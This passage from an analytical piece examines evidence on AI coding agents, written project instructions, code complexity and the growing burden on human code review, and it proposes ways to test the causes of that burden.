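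*A Few Pages of Markdown* (2026), a study of 441 code repositories, provides the most direct evidence for a link with constraints. It compared projects that had committed instructions for AI tools, such as coding standards, with projects that had not. Agents increased commits by 28–38% with or without instructions. In projects the study classes as agent-first, however, a measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by 53% without instructions and 27% with them. Warnings from automatic code checks rose 1.7 times as much without instructions as with them.

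The written rules may have caused that difference, but teams that write rules for their agents are probably also more careful in other ways, or may use better models. The study therefore treats its result as a hypothesis. It doesn't show whether the agents followed the instructions, and it measured code quality, not review time.

The best data for separating these explanations would be a sample of review comments from before and after adoption, with each requested change labelled by cause:

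- a requirement in the task that the code doesn't meet
- a written project rule that it breaks
- an ordinary bug
- a design the reviewer disagrees with
- an expectation nobody had written down

If broken constraints explain the bottleneck, the first two groups should account for most of the additional requests. The labels would need to distinguish agent-written from human-written pull requests, and the people labelling them shouldn't know which is which. Running the same automatic checks on the first version of every pull request would also help. If the code breaks no more rules than before but reviewers request more changes, stricter standards are the more likely explanation.

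A firm could test the cause directly by randomly choosing half of its agent-written pull requests and running executable checks on them, like those in Sharma's experiment, that return violations to the agent before any person sees the code. If review time and requested changes fall by a lot for that half, broken constraints were a major part of the problem. If reviewers still request as many changes, they are mostly responding to something else. To test for a shortage of reviewers who know the code, the firm could give some teams more of those reviewers' time.

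### Signs of larger gains

The tools have improved since most of this data was collected. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in early 2025. The effect on their commits stabilized over the following months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November. The effect for early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, did not rise later. This suggests that better models caused most of the improvement, and that the estimates above understate how much code the agents of late 2026 can add.

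How much finished work faster coding produces will depend heavily on review. Woodruff reports two projections from the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper. Software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. These figures come from extending a simplified model five years into the future, so the difference between them is more informative than either number.

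AI could also speed up code review, but it still did little of the reviewing by early 2026. Nearly 80% of the firms in the August data had used AI review tools by March, according to Pipeline Mag, but the tools commented on only 10.8% of pull requests.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) is a case study of a company where automated review went much further and management told developers to double their output with AI. A developer's rate of pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience. It reached 1.5 times the original rate under the strictest controls, and the company met its target ten months after setting it.

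Review became lighter at this company, unlike at the typical firm in Chen and Stratton's data. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review soon covered more of them than people did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, as did the number of fixes after merging. This is good evidence that serious failures did not rise sharply. But a change that breaks a naming rule or lacks documentation still works, so developers would probably leave it in place, and neither measure would count it.
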